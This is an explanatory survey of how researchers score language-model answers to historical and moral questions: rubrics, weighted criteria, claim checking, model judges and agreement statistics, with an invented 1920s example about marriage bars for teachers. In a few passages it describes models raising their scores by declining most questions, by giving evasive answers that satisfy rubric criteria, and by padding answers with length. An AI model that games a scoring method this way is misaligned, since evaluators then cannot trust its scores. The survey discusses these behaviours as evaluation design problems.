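# Scoring language model answers against historical and moral standards: rubrics, model judges and human checks

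## What does it mean to score an answer against a historical or moral standard?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on the text it learned from. Researchers now ask these models questions about the past, such as what doctors in 1900 knew about a disease, whether a newspaper reader in 1925 expected another war, or what a school board at that time thought was right to do. The models answer in prose, often a paragraph or more, and someone has to decide how good each answer is. Researchers usually report the result as a percentage and call it "accuracy".

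An answer that faithfully reflects the views of 1925 can still be factually wrong, and even if its facts are correct, it can be morally indefensible.

### Historical models

Some of the models given these questions are ordinary commercial chatbots that a researcher asks to write as a person of the period would. Others are historical models, trained only on text written before a stated cutoff date. Evans named these "vintage" models in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models* and allowed almost any cutoff, such as 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD.

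The most frequent example is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented in *Introducing talkie* as the largest historical model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931: books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Its developers chose that date because works up to the end of 1930 were out of copyright in the United States, not because it marked a turning point in history. To make the model converse, they trained it further on material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and then on replies that a modern model had graded.

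People put questions to such models for several reasons. One is to test forecasting. A model that has read nothing later than 1930 can't have read about what happened in 1940, so anyone can fairly compare its predictions for that year with events. Another is to test invention. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Historians have a third use. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen proposes using them to explore the "mental furniture" of an era, meaning the assumptions, authorities and habits of association within which people thought. He is dismissive of the easier alternative of telling a commercial chatbot to act like Abraham Lincoln, which adds some period diction to a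 chatbot built to please users in 2026.

That criticism is fair, but it does not settle which kind of model gives better answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested historical and commercial models on English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. The historical models led when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer. When the models had to write their own answers, the historical ones could not compete with the commercial ones, and no model was fully persuasive.

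A training cutoff of 1930 doesn't make talkie answer like someone from 1930 either. Breen asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median reply was around 1860. In reply to another question, it said that Buchanan was president and Lincoln was likely to succeed him. Text written after 1930 can also get into the training data through misdated books and modern introductions to old ones, which is called leakage. Levine and colleagues report that talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

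### From question to score

The usual procedure starts with a question and a rubric, the written scoring rules for that question. The rubric lists criteria that an answer can meet or fail, or meet to some level, and often includes a reference answer that the researchers accept as correct. The model under test answers the question. A second language model, the model judge, uses the rubric to mark the answer on each criterion, and the researchers combine the marks into a score with simple arithmetic. They then run a spot check, in which a person, preferably one who knows the period, grades a sample of the same answers, and they compare that person's marks with the judge's.

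Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) illustrate the central steps in *A Language Model from 1913*. They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and wrote a question for each, asking whether the model knew about the event and, if so, what it was and in what year it happened. They removed the questions that gave away a year, had a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, answer the rest, and kept the 1,744 it answered correctly, using its answers as the reference answers. Each historical model then answered the same questions, and Gemini marked the replies, given the event, the year and its own earlier answer.

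It scored the replies under two rules. The strict rule required the right year and some correct information beyond a rewording of the question, while the relaxed rule did not require the year. On the 719 events before its cutoff, the conversational version of talkie scored 34.5% under the strict rule and 53.3% under the relaxed one. The replies and the judge were the same, so the gap of almost 19 percentage points is due to the rule alone.

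A judge is needed because string matching, which compares the characters of a reply with those of the reference answer, fails when the reply is prose. String matching would nearly be enough for checking the year, since the four digits either appear in the reply or they don't. But suppose the reference answer is "the board dismissed her when she married". The reply "she lost her post on her wedding day" is right but shares almost no words with the reference, while "the board never dismissed her when she married" is wrong but contains every word of it.

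Scoring has to allow for disagreement as well as paraphrase. Underwood and colleagues point out that many questions about the past have more than one correct answer, and that these answers may contradict each other because people at the time disagreed. Their test therefore compares a model's reply with several genuine answers and with convincing false ones, instead of requiring one particular wording.

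### The three standards

A rubric must score answers against some standard. Three standards are in use, and most of the confusion about these scores comes from switching between them.

An answer meets the **period standard** if someone in the stated time and place could have given it. It meets the **hindsight standard** if it agrees with present-day knowledge. It meets the **moral standard** if its verdict, or the reasoning behind the verdict, is morally sound by norms that the grader has to name.

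The first two standards can give different results when an answer is about the future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* records talkie's answer to whether a second world war was coming. The answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. This is entirely believable as a view from 1930, but the forecast was wrong. The moral standard hardly applies here, since the answer neither recommends nor excuses anything.

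The test by Luo and colleagues shows the same split in its scoring. A correct description of an event counts in the model's favour, as knowledge, if the event happened before the model's cutoff, and against it, as leakage, if the event happened after. A fluent and true account of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 would fully succeed by the hindsight standard, but it is a fault for a model with a cutoff of 1913.

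The period standard is also a fairly low bar, because an answer passes if *someone* in the period could have given it, however few people would have. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object that talkie's training text probably overrepresents white, male and elite writers, and that a casual user will take their opinions for what everybody believed. One of their examples is a reply declaring women intellectually inferior to men. The reply passes because people in the period certainly wrote such things, but the objection is a good one, since a reader may infer from the pass that everybody agreed.

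### An invented example: the married teacher

For example, people argued over whether a school board should dismiss a woman teacher when she married. The following invented answer stands in for one from a model trained on American text from before 1931.

> A board does right to ask for a lady teacher's resignation upon her marriage. She has then a husband, whose duty it is to maintain her, while her salary is wanted by some single woman with a living to earn. Her thoughts, besides, will be with her own household, and the schoolroom must suffer for it.

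The invented answer easily passes by the period standard. *Marriage Bars* (Goldin, 1988), a study of these rules, cites surveys which found that in 1928 61% of American school boards would not hire a married woman as a teacher, and 52% would not keep one who married while under contract. The answer's reasons also fit the period. *The Effects of Prohibiting Marriage Bars* (Kim and Tsao, 2024) quotes newspapers of 1921 on working wives who were "neglecting home duties" and taking money from "needy unmarried women", which matches two thirds of the invented answer.

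The answer would fail if it also cited a 1932 federal order in support. That order told government offices facing layoffs to dismiss workers whose spouses also held federal jobs, and no one writing before 1931 could have known about it.

A historical standard depends on place as much as date. In 1930 the New South Wales government began discussing a bill to dismiss married women teachers. Its stated reason, according to Schoolhouse Museum's *Winifred Anderson and the Married Women's (Lecturers and Teachers) Act 1932*, was that these women held posts that should go to newly graduated men. A grader who knew only the American debate, which concerned needy single women, might well mark that reason down as inauthentic.

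To score the answer by the hindsight standard, a grader has to separate its claims. One is that a married teacher takes a single woman's place. Kim and Tsao tested a very similar claim by comparing Kentucky and North Carolina, which outlawed marriage bars for teachers in the 1930s, with neighbouring states that did not. The share of teachers who were married women rose by 4 percentage points, but a fall in the number of unmarried women teachers entirely offset the gain. The claim therefore held in those two states, even though the laws modestly raised women's overall participation in paid work.

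The claim that the schoolroom must suffer does worse under the hindsight standard. Kim and Tsao report it as a belief of the time, and add that the stereotype reversed once married women entered the workforce in large numbers. Goldin quotes a personnel director of the mid-1950s, whose firm had once barred married women, praising the "maturity and steadiness" of older women workers. That is one employer's opinion about another kind of job, so a careful grader would mark the claim as unsupported rather than false. The hindsight standard can't be used to score claims about duties, such as the husband's duty to maintain his wife, because no fact discovered since 1930 could confirm or refute them.

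A grader can score the verdict against the moral standard once they name a norm. One candidate is Article 11 of the 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women, which requires states to prohibit "discrimination in dismissals on the basis of marital status". The verdict fails outright by that norm, regardless of the finding about Kentucky and North Carolina. A grader might instead choose the norm that scarce work should go to whoever needs it most, which Goldin describes as part of the social consensus of the 1930s. The reasoning then earns some credit, but it is undermined by how rarely employers applied the same rule to men.

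So the same few sentences pass, partly pass or fail depending on the standard. The opposite answer, that a board should ignore marriage and look only at the teaching, satisfies the 1979 convention. It also passes the period standard, because people said it at the time. Montana Women's History's *The Debate over Employing Married Women as Teachers* quotes a Mrs. W. J. Christie of Butte, who argued in 1913 that "The test of employment should be efficiency and nothing else." In 1927 the women's clubs of Billings recruited three candidates for the school board to fight the city's new marriage bar, although all three lost, which suggests that it was a minority view.

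Suppose a model scores 80% for "accuracy" on a hundred questions like this one. If the standard isn't stated, the score could describe a model that answers as someone in 1930 would have, one that answers like a well-informed modern historian, or one that condemns what it should by modern moral standards. Averaging the three standards into one score would make it even harder to interpret, because a model could then make up for bad history with good moral judgments.

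### Reliability and validity

Once the standard is named, whether the grading can be trusted depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same answer the same score. Validity is how well the score measures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable test may not be valid.

Suppose a model is asked about schools in Livingston, Montana, in the late 1890s and replies that the town lets married women teach. Three graders mark the reply by the period standard. They have all read about marriage bars and assume that every town had one until the 1960s, so they all fail the reply as an anachronism. They are wrong, because Livingston lifted its rule against married teachers in 1896. Adding a fourth grader with the same reading would have made the result look more reliable without correcting the error.

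The same thing can happen with a model judge, and it is harder to notice. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their results lean towards events that a modern model knows, because Gemini both selected their questions and scored the replies. Running the judge again would not reveal this, because the scores could be identical every time and the test would still leave out any event that Gemini could not describe, even if readers in 1913 knew it well.

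## How does a rubric turn a long answer into a number?

The answer about the married teacher contains a verdict and several reasons, and reducing them to one number always loses some information. Researchers can give the answer one overall mark, rate it by level on several criteria, add up weighted yes-or-no criteria, check its claims one at a time, or compare it with a reference answer. Many tests combine these methods.

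### Overall marks and levels

In the simplest design, the grader reads the whole answer and gives it a single mark on a scale that usually has a short description of each level. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), for example, a model judge rated medical answers from 1 (a refusal that points the patient to safe help) to 5 (clearly dangerous advice).

An expert grading this way can recognise a good answer that nobody foresaw. But the mark comes without reasons, and experts' marks differ widely. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script with a model solution but no point scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average.

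Marking several criteria separately shows the reasons for a score. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), a tool that gives feedback on writing, multiplies each criterion's weight by the level the text reaches, adds the results and divides by the number of levels. In the paper's example, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and the text reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5. The sum is 280, which divided by 5 gives a score of 56 out of 100. Because the lowest level is 1, not 0, the worst possible text would still score 20.

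Levels allow partial credit, but graders have to agree on where one level ends and the next begins. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had a language model grade students' short science answers. It matched the human labels 76% of the time with two labels (correct and incorrect) and 57% of the time with five. More labels leave more room for error, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The most common mistake was confusing "partially correct" with "correct". Nagl cautions that two labels are not always better, because coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information.

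### Weighted yes-or-no criteria

Many recent tests use criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. An answer "meets" a negative criterion by committing the fault. The score is then:

**score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)**

An answer that does everything right and commits no fault scores 1.

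Suppose the model's answer about the married teacher had ended with one more sentence: "The federal order of 1932, against keeping man and wife both in government pay, rests on the same ground." A historian grades it with this rubric, written for the period standard:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is one that somebody in the United States defended in print before 1931 | 5 | Yes |
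| The answer gives a reason that somebody in the United States used in print before 1931 | 3 | Yes |
| The answer mentions that people at the time disagreed | 2 | No |
| The answer refers to an event, law or publication from after 1930 | −4 | Yes |

The weights of the criteria met add up to 5 + 3 − 4 = 4, and the positive weights add up to 10, so the score is 4/10 = 0.4. Without the extra sentence, the score would have been 0.8.

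Now suppose the historian replaces the criterion worth 5 with one from today's moral standard: "The verdict is consistent with the 1979 UN convention's ban on dismissing women for being married." The answer fails this criterion, so the criteria it meets now add up to 3 − 4 = −1, and its score is −0.1. Because three of the four criteria still concern the period, someone could carelessly still report the result as "historical accuracy". The change penalises only answers that side with the school boards. Mrs Christie's answer, that only efficiency should count, would get the 5 points under both versions.

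This arithmetic depends on the judge responding to the new wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested that on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion and leaving the answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures. Anyone who swaps one standard for another should check by hand that the verdicts change.

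Two papers treat negative scores differently, though both present their method as the scoring rule of the HealthBench test. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* lets single answers score below zero and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, raise each negative score to 0 before averaging. For two answers scoring −0.1 and 0.8, the first method gives 0.35 and the second 0.4.

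### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known large rubric set that experts wrote by hand. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria, weighted from −10 to +10. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part and that there are 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the work took 11 months. A model judge, GPT-4.1, applies the criteria.

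Ravichandran and colleagues, who were testing their own company's medical assistant, show how one conversation is scored. A clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 if the answer never directs the clinician to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help, so it scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12. With a call for help at the start, the same answer would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68.

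That single omission lost the answer 20 points because two criteria covered it. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) lists such overlap among the main ways rubrics fail, since it penalises the same thing twice. The double penalty is easy to defend in an emergency, but the author of a historical rubric could easily create one by accident, for example by giving points for "period language" and deducting them for "modern language".

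Physicians disagreed even when applying rubrics written by experts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgments and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Still, the finding supports the easy precaution of stating, in each historical question, the place, the year and the kind of person who is supposed to be answering.

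The criteria are fairly well supported. *Position* (2026) compared the criteria in a related set, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines, which supported 881 of the 985 criteria about medicine and contradicted 28. The weights are harder to justify. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, objects that the physicians gave no clear rationale for them. The same objection applies to the teacher rubric above. If the historian had set the penalty for an anachronism at −8 instead of −4, the score would have been 0 instead of 0.4, and the history of marriage bars gives no basis for choosing between the two penalties.

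Adding up points also favours long answers, because more text has more chances to meet a positive criterion. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) therefore subtracts a little from the score for every character beyond 2,000. On HealthBench Professional, an answer of 4,400 characters loses about 7 points out of 100.

Zheng and colleagues also object that an average rewards scattered hits even when the answer leaves out something essential. Their own Chinese test has 30 unweighted criteria per case, and an answer must meet at least 10 to get any credit. Each criterion from the tenth on earns 1/21, so an answer that meets 20 scores 11/21, or 52%. They chose 10 because practising doctors who answered 285 of the cases met an average of 10.19 criteria. The doctors would have scored about 34% on a plain average, so a low percentage on a rubric does not by itself mean that an answer is poor. The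 rubrics presumably describe a more thorough answer than a busy doctor writes.

### Checking one claim at a time

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) starts from the answer instead of a list of what it should contain. It splits the answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each state one piece of information, and checks each one against a chosen source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58.3% when checked against Wikipedia. Marking whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

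The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but the case of the married teacher doesn't. Newspapers and speakers before 1931 contradicted each other about her, and the most important part of the answer, that the board "does right", is a verdict that nobody can look up. A claim checker would have to skip that verdict and score the rest.

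The source used to check claims also determines which standard is applied, whether or not the researchers intend it. Checking against today's Wikipedia applies the hindsight standard. To apply the period standard, the researchers would need texts from before the cutoff date and a rule for cases where those texts disagree.

The FActScore formula measures only precision, the share of an answer's claims that are right, so a model can score 100% with one safe sentence. It also leaves out prompts the model declines to answer, which were 14.2% of the prompts given to ChatGPT. Later methods such as VeriScore set a target number of supported claims and combine precision with progress towards the target. If the target is 20 and 10 of an answer's 25 claims are supported, its precision is 0.4, its progress is 0.5, and the combined score (their harmonic mean) is 0.44.

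Amatya, Setty and colleagues examined this newer practice in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), while comparing five ways of training models to be more accurate. They found that true but irrelevant claims still earn credit. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on other factual requests. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. Splitting the same answer into claims twice produced identical lists less than half the time. These choices changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. A claim-checking score for a historical model would therefore mean little without the name of the source and the rules for relevance.

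Dates are difficult to handle when an answer is split into claims. One example is the sentence "In 1928, 52% of American school boards would not keep a teacher who married while under contract." If the splitting step drops the year, the remaining claim may match evidence from another decade, but if it keeps the sentence whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim false. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) propose keeping a core claim and attaching details such as the date as separate units, each of which counts towards the score. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would get two thirds of the credit, for the core claim and the condition about contracts. That seems fair if the date is mentioned in passing, but too generous if the question was when the rule applied.

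### Reference answers and rubrics written for the task

If a question has one right answer, the judge can compare the reply with a reference answer, as Luo and colleagues did for historical events. This works less well when several answers are defensible. Nagl describes a test on German law cases in which the judge and the human graders disagreed most on presentation and on results that an answer reached by a different route from the reference solution. German examination law forbids marking a defensible solution wrong for taking a different route. In the teacher example, a judge using a single reference answer that defended the marriage bar would mark Mrs Christie's reply wrong, although she gave it in 1913.

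Nagl's review covers research up to October 2026 and compares eight ways of grading open-text legal answers, including ranking them in pairs. Its main finding is that a rubric written for the task improves a model judge's agreement with human graders more than anything else does. One study of German exams measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. Without guidance, agreement was 0.31 for criminal law and 0.58 for public law. With a sample solution and a grading scheme, it rose to 0.60 and 0.91, and the scheme helped more than the solution. On four American law school finals, a judge that had the professor's rubric tracked the professor's marks better than one with a bare prompt.

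The evidence is less solid than those figures suggest. The German study used only 87 scripts, and the same additions lowered the agreement of a slightly newer model. In another study, attorneys graded answers written at three levels of quality. Their rubric scores barely recovered the right order, while comparing the answers in pairs recovered it almost perfectly. Nagl also found no study that had tested whether a model judge gives proper credit to a defensible alternative, a test historians would need.

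A model judge with a good rubric can also miss a fatal error. In a Polish exam for a public procurement appeals board, a model judge given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental mistakes, giving them 8 to 37 points.

### What makes a criterion gradable

*Rubricon* (2026) and *RubricArmor* (2026) describe systems in which language models write rubrics, and give nearly the same advice on individual criteria. Each criterion should test one thing, contain all the information the grader needs, and make clear what counts as a pass. "Shows a good grasp of 1920s attitudes without anachronism" breaks all these rules. The first two criteria in the table above do better, but they still rely on the judge to know what was in print before 1931. The historian should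 attach a list of documented verdicts and reasons from both sides of the debate, and say how to treat a reason that is not on the list.

To give partial credit, a rubric writer can either define a middle level for a criterion or split the criterion in two. If a reply describes an event correctly but gets the year wrong, separate criteria for the description and the year will show which part was right. Nagl recommends yes-or-no criteria and wants graders to keep "not met" separate from "not applicable" and "uncertain", which a simple yes or no would merge.

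**Refusals.** Under the weighted formula, a model that declines to answer meets no criteria and scores 0. The teacher answer scored −0.1 after the change of standard, so a model could score higher by declining. SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions that *Thomson* (2026) describes, has a separate grade for "not attempted". Its final score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted, so declining carries a penalty, but not a severe one. Amatya and colleagues show why both figures matter. One of their trained models declined 85% of the questions, up from 81%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, although it answered no more questions correctly overall.

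The evasive reply "People held various opinions on this matter" would score 0.2 on the teacher rubric because it mentions disagreement. The historian could prevent this by requiring the answer to state an opposing view. *Rubricon* automatically looks for criteria that weak or evasive answers can satisfy and removes them. Criteria that reward the absence of a fault need particular care. If "contains no anachronism" earned points, a blank page would earn them, so it is safer to make anachronism a negative criterion.

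A rubric that penalises anachronisms has to specify the cutoff date, whether modern words count as well as later events, and whether three anachronisms lose more points than one. It also has to specify whether an anachronism only loses points or fails the whole answer. With a weight of −4, a reply that cites a law from the future can still score 0.4, which some historians would find absurd. The Polish exam is a good reason to decide this before grading. Another useful rule, from German law, is not to count an error again in the steps that follow from it. If a model treats the year as 1860, as talkie often seems to, and then reasons consistently from that date, the grader should penalise the date once.

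### Writing and revising the rubric

Expert rubrics take a long time to produce. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians spent 8 to 16 hours on each case, and review took another 2 to 4 hours. Having a model write the rubric is much faster, but Nagl reports that generated rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones. A model can still write a first draft if an expert checks each criterion and sets the weights.

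The first version of a rubric usually changes once people apply it to real answers. Bai and colleagues note that people's criteria tend to drift as they read more answers, and that they add, split and reword criteria. Some of these changes are useful because answers reveal gaps that nobody anticipated. But the rubric may come to describe the answers its writers happen to have seen. Suppose a historian reads fifty replies from one model, notices that most of them mention the husband's duty to maintain his wife, and adds three points for mentioning it. That model's score goes up, and a second model whose replies argue from efficiency falls behind, although people made both arguments before 1931.

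The choice of questions can have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues graded answers from three models and dropped the cases where the answers scored above 50%. They later report scores of 39.6% to 52.1% for 11 models, which partly reflect this selection.

To guard against this, researchers can revise the rubric on one set of answers and report scores on another. If they want to make claims about new questions, the second set should also contain new questions. Nagl recommends finalizing the rubric before grading begins. If a defect turns up later, the graders should correct it in a new numbered version and regrade every answer the change affects.

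Revising a rubric until the model judges agree with each other isn't enough to make them agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model, without consulting any human grades, rewrote the parts of a rubric that a panel of model judges had disagreed on. Afterwards the judges agreed with each other more often, but they agreed with people no more than before.

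## Can a small language model be trusted to do the grading?

Grading with rubrics can require a great many separate judgments. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 12,337 criteria to 18 models' answers to a test of Chinese legal questions, which comes to more than 220,000 judgments. Few research groups could pay experts to make that many, and the largest language models are expensive too, so researchers would like to use a small, cheap model for the grading.

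Small models here range from those with 7 or 8 billion parameters that run on a researcher's own machine to the cheaper products of OpenAI and Anthropic. The cheaper commercial models can grade about as consistently as the best ones when they can see an official answer. The results are much less reassuring for answers that need interpretation, as most answers to historical and moral questions do.

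### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark. It can mislead when nearly every answer passes. Suppose two graders mark 100 answers like this:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **First grader fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each grader passes 90 answers, and two graders who handed out 90 passes at random would both pass an answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time. They would agree on 82% of the answers without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

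**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If both graders had passed the same 45 answers, failed another 45 and disagreed about the other 10, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

The low kappa in the first case points to a real weakness. The graders failed 15 different answers between them but agreed on only five of those. If "fail" means that an answer contains an anachronism, these graders can't reliably spot anachronisms, even though they agree 90% of the time.

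Macro-F1 shows the same weakness. For one label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of the true cases that a grader finds. If we treat the first grader's marks as correct, the second grader's F1 is 0.94 for "pass" and 0.50 for "fail". Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.72, so the rare label counts as much as the common one.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

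**ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover variance)**

The leftover variance comes from graders reacting differently to particular answers. An ICC of 1 means the graders are interchangeable, and an ICC near 0 means the score hardly depends on the answer. This version of the ICC measures whether graders give the same score, not just the same ranking. A judge that scored every answer ten points higher than a human grader would still correlate perfectly with that grader, but the ICC would fall.

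The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the graders' disagreements have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC is 0.94. If the answers are all of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the ICC drops to 0.39, even though the graders disagree no more than before.

### Six cheap judges and 24 exam questions

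The strongest evidence for small judges comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), which used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from Chinese to physics. A large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first extracted the scoring rules from the exam boards' files. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it replies. This produced six answer sheets, one for each combination of model and effort level, and the same six combinations graded every sheet three times.

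No human marked the answers. Lin instead anchored the scale with two added sheets, a blank one that should earn nothing and one with the official answers that should earn nearly full marks. The judges gave the blank sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers 99.0% of full marks on average. The second check covers only 16 of the 24 questions because the other eight had no published answer. The experiment produced 3,456 verdicts, including those on the anchors.

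The choice of judge had little effect on the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the six judges was 0.922. More reasoning effort raised Luna's score as a writer from 0.790 to 0.934 but changed a judge's marks by at most 0.006. Lin also tested two expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and their marks were as close to the cheap judges' consensus as the cheap judges' own marks were. The most expensive pair of judges had a lower ICC (0.813) than the cheapest pair (0.913).

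Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six judges grade the same answers again.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | ICC | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer, but no criteria or levels | 0.888 | 0.016 |
| Nothing | 0.628 | 0.074 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to the ICC. Without the official answer as well, the judges had to work out the answers themselves. They could do this for a mathematics question and a civics question, and still separated the writers on those as clearly as before. On questions that they could only check against the official answer, the spread between the writers fell by about two thirds. More reasoning effort also began to help the judges.

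The anchors show that the judges used the ends of the scale correctly, but they are easy tests. When the official answer is in both the rubric and the answer sheet, a judge only has to match them. The anchors provide little evidence about whether a half-right answer deserves 0.4 or 0.6, and Lin acknowledges that the results can't show agreement with a human examiner.

On the six questions for which the exam boards published no criteria, the ICC was only 0.466. It was low because the judges gave every writer nearly the same mark, not because they disagreed more than usual. The standard deviation between answers was 0.043, about a fifth of its usual size, while the judges' marks for the same answer differed by about as much as they did on questions with detailed criteria (0.080 of full marks, compared with 0.085 to 0.092).

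Most of those six questions asked for free writing. The essays that had criteria showed the same pattern, and the six writers' scores were within 0.04 of each other even with a 26-level rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from mediocre prose. Lin can't tell which without human markers. This matters for historical questions because an account of what people thought in 1925 is more like an essay than a physics answer.

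### Official answers or criteria?

Lin's result seems to contradict Nagl's conclusion that a rubric written for the task is what most improves a judge's agreement with human graders. The conflict is partly about definitions, since Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. But some of it is real, because in the German law exams Nagl describes, the grading scheme helped more than the sample solution did.

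Lin's ICC measures how well judges agree with each other, while Nagl's figures measure how well they agree with people. The removal experiment was also small, with 12 questions. Three had no official answer to keep, and only five of the 12 separated the writers clearly enough for Lin to measure what happened to the spread.

The most likely explanation is the kind of question. A physics problem usually has one right result, so a judge that has that result can recognise a correct answer, but a law exam allows several defensible arguments, and the judge needs to have the points that earn credit for each.

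Experiments in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho (2026), support this explanation. The experiments kept the judges and the texts the same and changed only what each judge could see. A reference answer helped when the question had a single right answer, but did harm when the task was to summarise a news article, because many different summaries are acceptable. When the judge could see the article itself, a larger share of its complaints pointed at real errors, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Presumably the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

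Giving the judge a reference summary without the article did not help. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552 with only the reference and 0.565 with neither, where 0.5 is chance. All three judges given the article reached at least 0.775, although the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed, but these measurements don't depend on the theory.

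Even an official answer and criteria together aren't always enough, as the Polish appeals board exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) showed. The judgments in that exam were long legal documents in which one basic mistake could undermine everything else. Comparing an answer point by point with the official one can miss that kind of mistake.

### Agreement with experts

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) compares model judges with people, which Lin's experiment does not. The test has 1,100 questions in law and finance and 19,356 yes-or-no criteria, all written by 182 professionals. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three model judges marked which criteria the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met.

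| Grader compared with the experts | Macro-F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |

The small model o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa was slightly higher than theirs and its macro-F1 slightly lower, so the figures don't show that either is better. Akyürek and colleagues chose it as their judge because it cost less than GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, another cheap model, did worse on both measures, so researchers can't expect the same result from every small model.

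Experts agreed with each other only modestly (a kappa of 0.589), even though the criteria were supposed to be objective. Independent experts who reviewed the criteria accepted 93.9% of them, so experts can approve a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. A model judge that reaches a similar kappa with an expert is roughly as good as a second expert, but a separate statistical test is needed to determine whether it can replace one.

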